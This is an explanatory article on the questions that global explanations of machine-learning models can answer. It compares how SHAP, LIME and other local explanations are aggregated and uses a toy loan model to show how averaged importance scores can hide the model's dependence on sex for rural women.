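# Which questions global explanations of a machine-learning model can answer, and where they fail

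## Questions about a whole model, and the methods that try to answer them

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of values describing a case, one for each of the model's features, and returns an output. For a bank's credit model, the features might be an applicant's income, age and address, and the output a score. An image classifier takes pixels, or patches of neighbouring pixels, and returns a label such as "wolf"; a text classifier takes words. In the usual notation, f is the trained model, x is the list of one case's feature values, d is the number of features and f(x) is the output. A learning algorithm, not a programmer, produces the rule that f follows, by fitting examples. With a deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the result can be accurate while its owner does not know whether, say, it treats men and women alike.

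Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make machine-learning models understandable. Much of it produces local explanations, which account for a single prediction, such as why an applicant got a particular score. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole population or input space. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) point out in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that anyone who has a full global explanation can use it to explain a single prediction. Getting from local explanations to a global one is harder. They describe working up from single cases to clusters of cases and then to the model, and add that researchers often settle for understanding highly complex models one part at a time.

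Local and global explanations cover different regions of inputs. For explanations that are themselves simple models, *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) requires a local one to approximate f well inside a ball around one input, and a global one to do so on every input relevant to the task. The support is the set of inputs that can occur under the data distribution. A 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job lies outside it, though a credit model would still return a score for her. Many explanation methods feed such inputs to a model, so some of the theory uses the extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own distribution but all features are independent. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, produce it by shuffling each column of a data table separately. The shuffled table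 has as many 19-year-olds and as many people with thirty years' service as before, but some rows may now combine the two.

### A loan model with three features

Consider a lender whose model has three yes-or-no features. Income I is 1 for applicants with a high income, sex A is 1 for women, and R is 1 for applicants with a rural address; otherwise each is 0. Income and sex are fair coins, 10% of applicants are rural, and the three features are independent of one another. The model computes

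score = 0.4 + 0.5·I − 0.4·A·R

and the lender approves every applicant who scores 0.6 or more.

| Applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| High income, anyone but a rural woman | 0.9 | approve |
| High income, rural woman | 0.5 | reject |
| Low income, anyone but a rural woman | 0.4 | reject |
| Low income, rural woman | 0.0 | reject |

So the lender approves every high-income applicant except rural women. Sex is a protected attribute, meaning the decision should not depend on it. Real credit models have far more features and no formula short enough to read, but with this one anyone can work out the true answer to a question and compare a method's output with it. All eight combinations of the features occur, and because the features are independent, the extended distribution is the same as the ordinary one. The score and the decision are different functions of the same features, so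 anyone asking about "the model" has to say which of the two they mean.

### Explaining one prediction

The most common local explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, can also compute these gradients, which people draw as a heat map for images. A gradient describes the model only near the given input, so it can be zero for a feature that contributed a lot if the output has levelled off there. Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a reference input, such as all zeros, to the actual input.

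LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make many altered copies of an input, deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and run the model f on each copy. They then fit a linear model with only a few features to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. The linear model only has to match f near that one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter there may not matter globally, and vice versa.

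Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took from game theory a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together, and built SHAP on it. Write v(S) for the output to expect when one knows only the features in a set S: those features keep the values of the applicant in question, and v(S) is the average of f as the remaining features vary over the population. The SHAP value of feature i is then

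φᵢ(x) = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term in square brackets is the change from adding feature i to S. The weight w(S) is the share of all orderings of the d features in which exactly the members of S come before i, so φᵢ is the average change from adding feature i over all orderings. The SHAP values of an input add up to f(x) minus the average output. For a linear model with independent features, each value is the feature's coefficient times its difference from the mean. For example, if a score rises by 0.01 with every extra thousand euros of income, an applicant who earns ten thousand euros more than average has a SHAP value of 0.1 for income.

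Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive attribution that satisfies three conditions they consider desirable, including that the values add up correctly. The proof does not settle how to fill in the features outside S. One can draw them from the whole population (the marginal or interventional version) or only from people who share the known values (the conditional or observational version). Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version and treated the marginal one as an approximation that assumes independent features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the marginal version is now more widely used because conditional distributions are hard to sample. When features are correlated, the two versions give different numbers for the same prediction, and the marginal version evaluates the model on impossible people like the 19-year-old with thirty years' service.

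Every other attribution method involves a similar choice, such as a reference input or a neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no feature attribution is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Two other kinds of local explanation don't give each feature a score. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would alter the outcome, such as "the lender would have approved you if you earned three thousand euros more a year". It helps people who want to know what to do next. An anchor is a set of features whose values make the outcome unlikely to change when the other features vary. If the outcome cannot change, the set is a sufficient reason. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*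 (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) describes an applicant with low debts whose income is below a lender's threshold. Income alone is a good local explanation of the refusal, since the lender will probably refuse anyone with that income.

### What people ask about a whole model

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) gives some evidence of what users want to know. Liao and colleagues compiled typical questions from the technical literature into a list, the XAI Question Bank, and used it to interview 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM. The interviews yielded 170 questions that users ask about AI products, 124 of which fitted the bank's nine categories. Most of the categories concern data, performance or single predictions, but one, "How", concerns the model as a whole. It includes questions about whether the system uses a given feature, how it weighs different features,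 and how a given feature affects its predictions. They found that many of the global questions were just about the top features or whether the model used a certain one. Only a few, from users with a background in AI, went into technical detail.

The bank contains questions that designers at one company remembered users asking. For *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues instead recorded 12 art historians using an image-search tool. The researchers found 11 questions that the bank lacked, six of them about the interface and the output. They also had trouble telling some of the bank's questions apart. For example, "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" often fitted the same remark.

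When a question is worded loosely, a method can answer a slightly different one without anyone noticing. *TalkToModel* (2022), a conversational system for questioning a model, responds to "What features does the system consider?" with a ranking of features by importance. Someone who wants to know whether a lender considers sex at all would have to guess how low sex must rank for the answer to be no. Researchers therefore use queries, which are questions about a model stated precisely enough to have a definite answer.

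The simplest question is whether a model depends on a feature, meaning that two inputs that differ only in that feature can get different outputs. For the lender, the question is whether any applicant's decision would change if only the applicant's sex changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the same idea in reverse and discard a feature if any two inputs in a stated set that agree on all the other features get the same output. The answer can depend on whether that set is the support or something larger.

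Some questions are about how much a feature contributes, such as how many points sex moves the score on average over all applicants. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) includes a question of this type, about which features most influence a model's overall predictions, and matches it with several methods, including SHAP. "Influence" can mean at least two quantities, the change in the output or the loss of accuracy without the feature, and they need not agree. The direction of the effect, such as whether a rural address raises or lowers the score, is a separate question.

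The answer to any of these questions may differ between groups. For example, sex may make more difference to rural applicants than to urban ones. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Deployed systems can have interactions by design. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people affected by algorithmic decisions want to know, describes the AMS algorithm, which the Austrian employment agency developed to score job-seekers' prospects. One of its inputs, whether a person has care obligations, applies only to women. Researchers sometimes want an explanation for one group only. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek, 2023) studies models that estimate the chance of scoring from a shot. It combines SHAP values over the shots of one player or team, because a single shot is too little to judge by and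 the full set of shots is too broad.

Sufficiency queries measure how often knowing certain features, such as an applicant's income, is enough to determine a lending model's decision. For a set of features K, Koriche and Bounia draw one applicant at random, then a second who has the same values for K, and take the probability that both get the same decision. This equals the corresponding local probability averaged over all applicants. In their lending example, income may be sufficient for one applicant but do poorly across the population, whereas income and debt-to-income ratio together sort applicants into groups whose members consistently get the same decision.

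Some questions are about the data, such as whether rural applicants have lower incomes than urban ones or whether address is correlated with sex. A feature correlated with a protected attribute is a proxy for it, and a model can reproduce a disparity through a proxy without receiving the attribute itself. The toy loan data has no proxies because its features are independent. The AMS algorithm has an input for the regional labour market, and when an interviewer explained to one participant in the 2024 study that it also stood in for place of residence, the participant found it "quite discriminatory". One has to look at the population to learn what such a variable stands for, because f alone does not contain that information.

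All these queries name a feature or a group in advance. A user who asks whether an image classifier relies on background snow to recognise wolves, an example from Vasu and Mangannavar (2026), in *GLARE*, already suspects the snow. Discovery means finding behaviour that nobody thought to check. Ribeiro and colleagues made such a discovery with a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The word was a spurious signal, meaning that it predicted the label in the training data but had no real connection with it. It was common enough to appear in the explanation of a single message, but the same inspection could easily miss a signal confined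 to a few messages in a thousand.

### Three routes to a global explanation

One can train a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the original and then read the simple model instead. The simple model is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the original. Koriche and Bounia distinguish surrogates from their own sets of features. A surrogate has to reproduce the decisions, while the features in a set K only have to determine them, so someone who knows K still does not know which values lead to approval.

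Other methods measure a feature's role over the data directly, without explaining individual predictions first. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's column and measures how much accuracy the model loses. LOCO ("leave one covariate out") compares the prediction error with and without the feature. A partial dependence plot shows, for each value of a feature, the model's average output if every case in the data had that value. It shows the direction of a feature's effect as well as its size, but Carrillo and colleagues note that with correlated features it averages over cases that are unlikely to occur, and that opposite effects can cancel out.

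The remaining method is to compute local explanations for many inputs and summarise them. With SHAP, people usually take the mean of a feature's absolute SHAP values over many inputs, called its aggregate SHAP value, and read it as a global importance score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list uses of SHAP in biology, medicine, physics and other sciences, and observe that researchers now often use these averages to decide which features to drop, a practice that had no theoretical guarantee. Ribeiro and colleagues instead show the user a small set of representative explanations.

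Vasu and Mangannavar's GLARE, an interface for image classifiers, keeps all the local explanations in a database. A language model turns a question such as "What percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall?" into a database command. Vasu and Mangannavar fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B for this task, and its commands returned the right result for 95.2% of 500 test questions. That figure measures how well the system translates questions. Whether the results are also true of the classifier depends on the local explanations and on how the commands count and combine them.

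## How local explanations are combined, and what the average hides

Anyone who builds a global explanation from local ones goes through four steps. They choose a set of inputs, explain the model's prediction on each one, combine the scores that each feature received, and rank the features by the result. With n inputs, the second step gives a table with n rows and one column per feature. Write Wᵢⱼ for the score of feature j on input i. Combining the scores means reducing each column to one number, and there are several formulas for that:

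- mean absolute score: (1/n) · Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|
- signed mean: (1/n) · Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ
- maximum: the largest |Wᵢⱼ| over all inputs i
- range: the largest Wᵢⱼ minus the smallest

A feature's aggregate SHAP value is the mean of its absolute SHAP values. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) note in *Summarize with Caution* that the SHAP software package ranks features by this mean by default, using the training data.

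The choice of inputs determines which population the result describes, and computing time limits that choice. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for one prediction of Google's Inception network, an image classifier. At ten minutes each, a thousand images take about a week. Explaining only a sample saves time, but a small sample can miss a group altogether. Rural women make up 5% of the loan applicants, so more than a third of random samples of 20 applicants would include no rural women.

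### The loan model's scores

For the loan model one can work out every applicant's SHAP values by hand and then combine them in all four ways.

| Feature | Mean absolute | Signed mean | Maximum | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rural address | 0.036 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Sex | 0.020 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

A rural woman scores 0.4 less than a rural man with the same income, but no number in the row for sex is close to 0.4. By the measure in the first column, sex matters less than a tenth as much as income.

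The signed means are zero however large the effects are. A SHAP value measures a departure from the population average, and when the features are independent, these departures cancel out over the whole population for every feature of every model. The signed mean is informative only within a group. For example, the mean SHAP value of sex is −0.02 for women and +0.02 for men.

To see where the 0.4 went, take the SHAP formula for the two features that interact. Income enters the score as a separate term and drops out of the differences, which leaves

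φ_sex = ½ · [v({A}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({A, R}) − v({R})]

In half of the orderings sex comes before address, and in the other half it comes after. Consider a rural woman. If sex comes first, her address is still unknown, and a woman of unknown address loses 0.04 on average, because only 10% of women are rural. The average applicant loses 0.02, so learning her sex changes the expected score by −0.02. If address comes first, the expected loss for a rural applicant of unknown sex is 0.2, and learning that she is a woman raises it to 0.4, a change of −0.2. The SHAP value is the average of −0.02 and −0.2, which is −0.11. The same calculation for the other applicants gives:

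| Applicant | Share of applicants | SHAP value of sex | SHAP value of address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural woman | 5% | −0.11 | −0.27 |
| Rural man | 5% | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| Urban woman | 45% | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Urban man | 45% | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The SHAP values of a rural man and a rural woman differ by 0.22 for sex and by 0.18 for address, a total of 0.4. Their addresses are the same, but SHAP divides the interaction between the two features, so nearly half of the effect of being a woman appears under address. The 0.22 difference for sex is centred on the average, so one applicant has a value of −0.11 and the other +0.11. The mean absolute value for sex is 0.02, because the 90% of applicants who live in towns have values of ±0.01 (0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.02).

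Suppose a model contains the term c·A·R, where a share p of the population has A = 1, a share q has R = 1, and the two features are independent. Then φ_sex = (c/2)·(A − p)·(R + q), and its mean absolute value is 2·|c|·p·(1 − p)·q, which is proportional to q, the relative size of the group with R = 1. If 1% of the applicants were rural instead of 10%, the aggregate SHAP value of sex would be 0.002, but a rural woman would still lose 0.4.

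Sex makes no difference to the score of an urban applicant, yet every urban applicant has a non-zero SHAP value for it, and these values account for 0.009 of the total of 0.020. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) examine this effect in *Regional Explanations* with a function that equals X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is zero or negative and X₃ + X₄ when X₆ is positive. For an input with negative X₆, the features X₃ and X₄ don't affect the output. SHAP still gives them non-zero values, in proportion to the probability that X₆ is positive, because it also averages over the orderings in which X₆ is not yet known. Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a fault in a local explanation, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. One can defend the SHAP value for sex as a comparison with the average applicant, since a woman of unknown address would have a slightly lower expected score. But SHAP values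 then already contain some averaging over the population before anyone combines them.

### Different statistics, different rankings

Okeson and colleagues compared feature rankings for two real models. They trained the first on US census data from 1994 (the Adult dataset) to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The second uses health data from the NHANES survey to predict a person's risk of dying compared with the typical risk. They computed SHAP values for all the training data and ranked the features by mean absolute value, range, typical range and top-three frequency. The typical range is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of a feature's SHAP values, which leaves out the extremes. The top-three frequency is the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest absolute SHAP values.

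In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people in the data had unusually high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a mean absolute value of only 0.43 but was in the top three for 34%. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count ranked high by typical range. The red count probably owes its large range to a few outliers.

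Before this comparison, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers about how they use interpretability tools. The interviews were not designed to ask about global rankings, but all ten said they used the mean-absolute ranking somewhere in their work. They used it to check that the top features were plausible, to choose features to study in depth, and to tell other people what a model had learned. Some already knew that it could miss a rare feature with a large influence. Nine had experience with SHAP, and Okeson and colleagues had recruited partly among people who wrote about such tools or contributed to them, so these were experienced users.

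Seven of the ten participants came back for a second study. Each received a notebook with one of the two models, the usual bar chart, and plots of the SHAP values of every feature. They had to say what the model had learned, how they would explain that to a non-developer, and what they would do next to debug it. They then answered the same questions using a second notebook that added the three other rankings. Three participants looked for features that ranked high on every list. Five looked for features whose rank changed and tried to find out why. One of them had listed capital gain as influential and now traced its high mean to outliers. Another explored the top-three ranking and found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and suggested missing or mistyped values.

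The participants became less sure of what their model had learned, which Okeson and colleagues count as a success. The plots in the first notebook already contained the same information, but most participants had focused on the three to five features at the top of the bar chart. Everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so part of the change may come from looking a second time. Several participants doubted that they would have time for four rankings in their normal work.

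Looking for disagreements between the rankings would work on the loan model, but only indirectly. Sex ranks last by mean absolute value, maximum and range, so the rankings alone would not reveal its effect. Address ranks second by mean absolute value but first by maximum, ahead of income, because rural women have a score of −0.27. A developer who plotted the address scores to find out why would see that rural applicants fall into two groups, at −0.09 and −0.27, and discover that the groups are men and women. The typical range would help less. If rural women and rural men each made up 4% of applicants, both groups would fall outside the percentiles that the statistic uses, and the typical range of sex would be 0.016.

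### Combining scores for words

A table of applicants has a value for every feature in every row, but in text each word is a feature, and most words are missing from most documents. Combining local explanations of a text model therefore requires weighing how often a word occurs against how much it affects the prediction when it does.

Ribeiro and colleagues combine local explanations to choose which LIME explanations to show a user who has time for only a few. They give each word j a global importance Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), where Wᵢⱼ is the word's weight in the explanation of document i, so Iⱼ grows with every document whose explanation includes the word. The coverage of a set of explanations is the sum of Iⱼ over all words that appear in at least one of them. Finding the set with the highest coverage is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases. Their method, submodular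 pick, starts with the explanation that covers most and repeatedly adds whichever one raises coverage most. Covering a word again adds nothing, so the method avoids showing near-duplicates. Its coverage is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible.

Two experiments tested whether submodular pick helps users choose the better of two classifiers. The first was a simulation that added ten artificial words associated with one class in the training data but not in the test data. It trained pairs of random forests that were equally accurate on validation data but at least five percentage points apart on test data. A simulated user who distrusted any artificial word in the explanations picked the better forest more often with submodular pick than with randomly chosen explanations, especially when it saw few explanations. In the second experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk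 chose between two versions of the "Christianity" and "Atheism" classifier. On web pages about the same subjects, the original was right 57.3% of the time, and a version trained without many of the spurious words was right 69.0% of the time. The second version was less accurate than the original on newsgroup messages, at 88.6%. Each worker saw six explanations of six words each, and those who saw explanations from submodular pick chose the better classifier more often than those who saw random ones.

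The spurious words in these tests were fairly common, each occurring in at least 10% of the training documents in each class. Coverage also counts a feature as covered once a single explanation gives it any weight. In the loan data, every applicant has non-zero SHAP values for all three features, so any one applicant achieves full coverage. The method could therefore stop after choosing an urban woman whose SHAP value for sex is −0.01. It needs explanations that leave most features out, as LIME's do, and even then it seeks one example of each feature rather than examples of the different ways the model uses it.

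Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) test the importance formula more closely in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* and propose a set of alternatives called GALE. The square-root formula rests on the assumption that words which occur more often have more effect on the model. Suppose "the" occurs in 1,000 reviews with a score of 0.01 each time, and "refund" in 16 reviews with a score of 0.5. Their importances are √10 ≈ 3.2 and √8 ≈ 2.8, so "the" ranks higher. GALE's first alternative divides the sum of absolute scores by the number of documents in which the word has a non-zero score, which gives 0.01 for "the" and 0.5 for "refund". This average assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs, so a word that is decisive for one topic and irrelevant to nineteen others would get a low average.

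The second alternative addresses this by looking at how a word's importance is spread over the classes. It computes the Shannon entropy Hⱼ of that spread, which is low when nearly all of the importance falls in one class and high when many classes share it. The word's importance is then

Iⱼ · (1 − (Hⱼ − H_min) / (H_max − H_min))

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. A word tied to a single class keeps all its importance, and a word spread evenly over all classes loses it.

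To compare the formulas, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from each document in order of their global rank and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A better ranking should produce a larger and earlier fall. They tested one classifier that labels sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp as positive or negative, and another that sorts newsgroup messages into 20 topics. The square-root formula did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and no better for the first few words. The average and the entropy-weighted formula both did much better, with the average slightly ahead on the two-class task and the entropy-weighted formula slightly ahead on the 20-class task. The study covers only LIME, and deleting up to 20 words from a single sentence leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data. This is less of a concern for the first few deletions,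 where the square-root formula already failed.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) combine anchors instead of numerical scores in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*. Their anchors are single words, and a language model supplies the random replacements for other words in the document. A word's average score is then the share of its occurrences that are anchors, so a word that occurs only once, as an anchor, gets the highest possible score. For a classifier of spam reviews for toys, ranking by the average put "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths" among the top words for one class, while ranking by the square root of the number of anchors put "it", "the" and "to" there.

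Their own formula assumes that some anchors are errors. They treat half of the anchors as unreliable, which makes a word's score twice its share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors. A common word like "the" has a large share of both, so its noise largely cancels out, and a word that occurs once has too small a share of the anchors to rank high. For the toy reviews, the formula gave "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", plus a few common words such as "not" and "but".

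The average did worst in Mor and colleagues' deletion tests, but it was one of the two good formulas in van der Linden and colleagues' tests. This is probably partly because the tests removed different words. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words in each document, so every document changed. Mor and colleagues removed only the 20 top words overall, which leaves most documents unchanged if those words are rare. Their test therefore favors formulas that rank common words highly, and it showed little difference between their own formula and the square root. A more direct check was to add a short sentence containing a top word to every document of the opposite class. For a classifier of sentiment in tweets about the coronavirus, adding "I bought hand sanitizers" lowered accuracy by 44%, while the same sentence without "hand" lowered it by 2%.

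Mor and colleagues also improved the code of the published anchor software, cutting the time to process 10,000 documents from almost two days to a little over an hour. Further shortcuts made the computation up to 30 times faster with little loss of quality. One shortcut ignores words that occur fewer than five times, which is harmless for a list of the most influential words but rules out finding a rare one.

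### Patterns read from a few explanations

Many users never compute an aggregate. They notice a pattern in a few explanations and assume that it holds for the model in general. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) measures how often such patterns hold. In its framework, a pattern must be a rule that specifies which words it applies to and the interval their scores should fall in. Coverage is the share of all words in the data to which the rule applies. Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the interval. Sharpness is one minus the probability that a randomly chosen score would fall in the interval, so a very wide interval has a sharpness near zero.

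Zhou and colleagues' first example is a sentence about a film that a sentiment classifier correctly labels as positive. SHAP gives "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score of −0.02, which suggests that the classifier gives strongly positive words a lot of weight and ignores function words. They tested each part as a rule. The first rule is that words at least as positive as "memorable" have scores of 0.48 or more. It covers 1.6% of words and holds for 3.1% of those. To make it hold for 90%, they had to lower the bound to −0.01, which leaves little more than the claim that positive words don't count against a positive label. The second rule, that function words such as "the" and "of" score between −0.05 and 0.05, holds 64% of the time.

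The study then simulated users who turned 1, 10 or 30 explanations, chosen at random or by submodular pick, into rules. One explanation gave rules of low validity. With ten, only one combination exceeded 80% validity, a rule for function words based on the middle 90% of the scores in randomly chosen sentences. Submodular pick generally did worse than random choice. It finds a wider variety of words but underrepresents common ones, and a rule about function words needs many examples of them. Starting from prior beliefs about how the model works also lowered validity, because the beliefs were mostly wrong. Giving each word its own rule scored best, but 30 explanations produced over 500 rules, in which similar words had very different intervals.

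Zhou and colleagues also wrote nine rules for the sentiment classifier, which took about three hours using 300 sentences and special software. The rules covered every word, and on 1,910 new sentences they were valid 89.4% of the time. Their sharpness was 26.2%, meaning that a random score would satisfy them about three times in four, so they describe the classifier only roughly. While writing the rules, Zhou and colleagues unexpectedly found that function words sometimes had more influence than strongly emotional ones, and that function words' scores leaned positive. They think this is because SHAP masks these words, which makes sentences ungrammatical, and the classifier rates ungrammatical sentences as more negative.

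Validity in this sense measures how well a rule fits the SHAP values, so if SHAP misrepresents the model, a perfectly valid rule can still be wrong about the model. High validity can also hide the cases that matter most. In the loan data, the rule that the SHAP value of sex lies between −0.01 and 0.01 is valid for 90% of applicants, which meets the target Zhou and colleagues set for their own rules. It fails only for the rural applicants, the only people whose scores depend on sex.

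### Splitting the inputs into regions

Several methods summarise parts of the data separately. For the loan model, the right split is between rural and urban applicants, though with a real model such a split is hard to find. Averaging the existing SHAP values within each group gives a mean absolute value for sex of 0.11 among rural applicants and 0.01 among urban ones. Recomputing the SHAP values with only the group itself as the population gives −0.2 for every rural woman and +0.2 for every rural man, a difference of 0.4, and exactly 0 for every urban applicant.

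*VINE* (Britton, 2019) looks for what the average hides in the curves of individual cases. Each curve shows how the model's output for one case changes as a single feature varies and the others stay fixed. A partial dependence plot is the average of these curves, and for the loan model it shows a drop of 0.04 from men to women. The individual curves are flat for 90% of applicants and drop by 0.4 for the rest. VINE groups curves with similar slopes. For each group, it finds the single condition on one feature, such as "address is rural", that best separates the group's members from all other cases. It merges groups with nearly the same condition. The user sees the average curve and a few exceptions, each with its condition. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, for example, whether it was a working day had little effect on most cases but a large effect on one group.

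A single condition cannot describe a group such as rural applicants with low incomes. VINE also compares every pair of curves, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of cases.

Splitting does not by itself fix the urban women's −0.01, because the SHAP values behind it use background data from outside the group. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this in *CohEx*, a method for what they call cohort explanations. They argue that if two models behave identically within a group, the group's explanation should be the same for both, even if the models differ elsewhere. CohEx starts by dividing the cases into groups at random and explains each case using only its own group as background data. It then regroups the cases to put neighbours with similar explanations together, and repeats both steps until the grouping stops improving.

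Their first test is an artificial model that predicts a disease from a patient's age and family history. Across all patients, age is the more important feature. Their preferred explanation divides patients into three groups. Both features matter for young patients with a strong family history, only age matters for middle-aged patients and for young ones with little family history, and neither matters much for older patients. Of the six methods they compared, only CohEx found a region where family history mattered more than age.

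On bicycle-rental data, the explanations within each of CohEx's groups were more alike than those of the other methods. When Meng and colleagues randomly changed the model outside a group, the explanation inside it moved by 0.50 on their measure, compared with 2.5 to 3.6 for the other methods. But repeated runs of CohEx on the same data give different groups. Meng and colleagues compared the groups from different runs using the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for identical groupings and around 0 for unrelated ones. CohEx scored 44% on the bicycle data and 33% on images of handwritten digits, while REPID, which splits the data with a decision tree, scored 100% on both. So if someone uses CohEx to find out which customers a model treats differently, the answer may change from one run to the next. CohEx is also slow, because it recomputes all the explanations each time the groups change.

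Amoukou and Brunel build their regional method, R-LOCO, on LOCO instead of SHAP. They train one model with all the features and one more for each feature left out, then record how much worse each case's prediction gets without that feature. They cluster cases with similar losses and use the average loss in each cluster to explain every case in it. To test the method, they used artificial functions that switch between formulas depending on the values of certain features, so the features that determine each output are known. The table shows the percentage of these features that each method ranked at the top.

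| Method | Linear formulas | Curved formulas | Formulas with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| LOCO over all data | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |
| SHAP | 41 | 30 | 44 |

SHAP and LIME, which are supposed to be local, did about as well as a global method or worse. The functions are built from separate regions, which suits R-LOCO, but it still missed a third of the relevant features when it had to find the regions itself and the formulas contained interactions. On two real datasets, Amoukou and Brunel masked the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much the predictions worsened. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the California house-price data it did best for the top three features, and a competing regional method did slightly better after that.

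R-LOCO loses the direction of an effect. With squared differences, the loan model's loss for sex is 0.04 for every rural applicant, man or woman, and 0 for every urban one. Amoukou and Brunel give an example where this stops the method from finding the regions at all. The output is X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative, so the losses are the same on both sides of X₁ = 0. To avoid this, they suggest keeping the signed difference as well.

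All these methods require choosing the number of regions, and each extra region gives the user more to read. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) lets the user make this choice afterwards by building a tree of explanations. At the bottom, every case has its own LIME explanation. A penalty on differences between the explanations of similar cases then grows step by step, so that explanations merge into groups and finally into a single one for the whole dataset. The user can choose any level of the tree. Unlike clustering finished LIME explanations, this merging takes account of how well each explanation still matches the model.

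*Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) describes a method that makes the trade-off between fidelity and coverage explicit. Each local explanation is a simple model that holds within a certain distance of one case. The user sets a maximum number of models and a minimum fidelity for each, and an optimisation program selects the models that together cover the most cases within those limits. In tests on medical data with more than two classes, the selections reached 90% fidelity and covered 40 to 50% of the cases, while existing methods that covered every case reached 70% fidelity. The more accurate summary therefore left at least half of the patients without an explanation. Small groups are the most likely to be left out because the program selects models by how many cases they cover. A model that described only the rural women would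 add 5% of the applicants to the total covered.

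## Does the model use a given feature?

A lender's model uses sex if its output depends on sex. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) measures dependence on a feature by the largest difference |f(x) − f(x′)| between inputs x and x′ that differ only in that feature. If this difference is zero, the model does not use the feature. For sex in the loan model it is 0.4, the gap between the model's outputs for rural men and rural women.

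Whether the function f depends on sex is a property of f alone, but whether men and women get equal outcomes also depends on who applies. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) calls the four-fifths rule the dominant US legal test for adverse impact. Under this rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender approves 50% of men and 45% of women, so the women's rate is 90% of the men's and the lender would pass, even though it turns down some women because they are women. A model that never receives sex as an input could still fail the rule if other inputs act as proxies for sex.

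### What a zero SHAP value proves

People often answer the question with SHAP values instead, and treat a feature as unused if its aggregate SHAP value is zero or close to it. This reasoning is partly sound, because a feature that the model ignores does have a value of zero in the marginal version of SHAP, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse. If the model ignores feature i, each term v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) in the SHAP formula compares two averages that differ only in how SHAP fills in that feature, so every term is zero. A non-zero marginal value therefore proves that the model uses the feature on some input, provided that the computation is exact. The loan model's aggregate value of 0.020 for sex is small, but it proves that the model uses sex. The conditional version of SHAP doesn't support this inference, because it can give an ignored feature a non-zero value if that feature is correlated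 with one the model uses.

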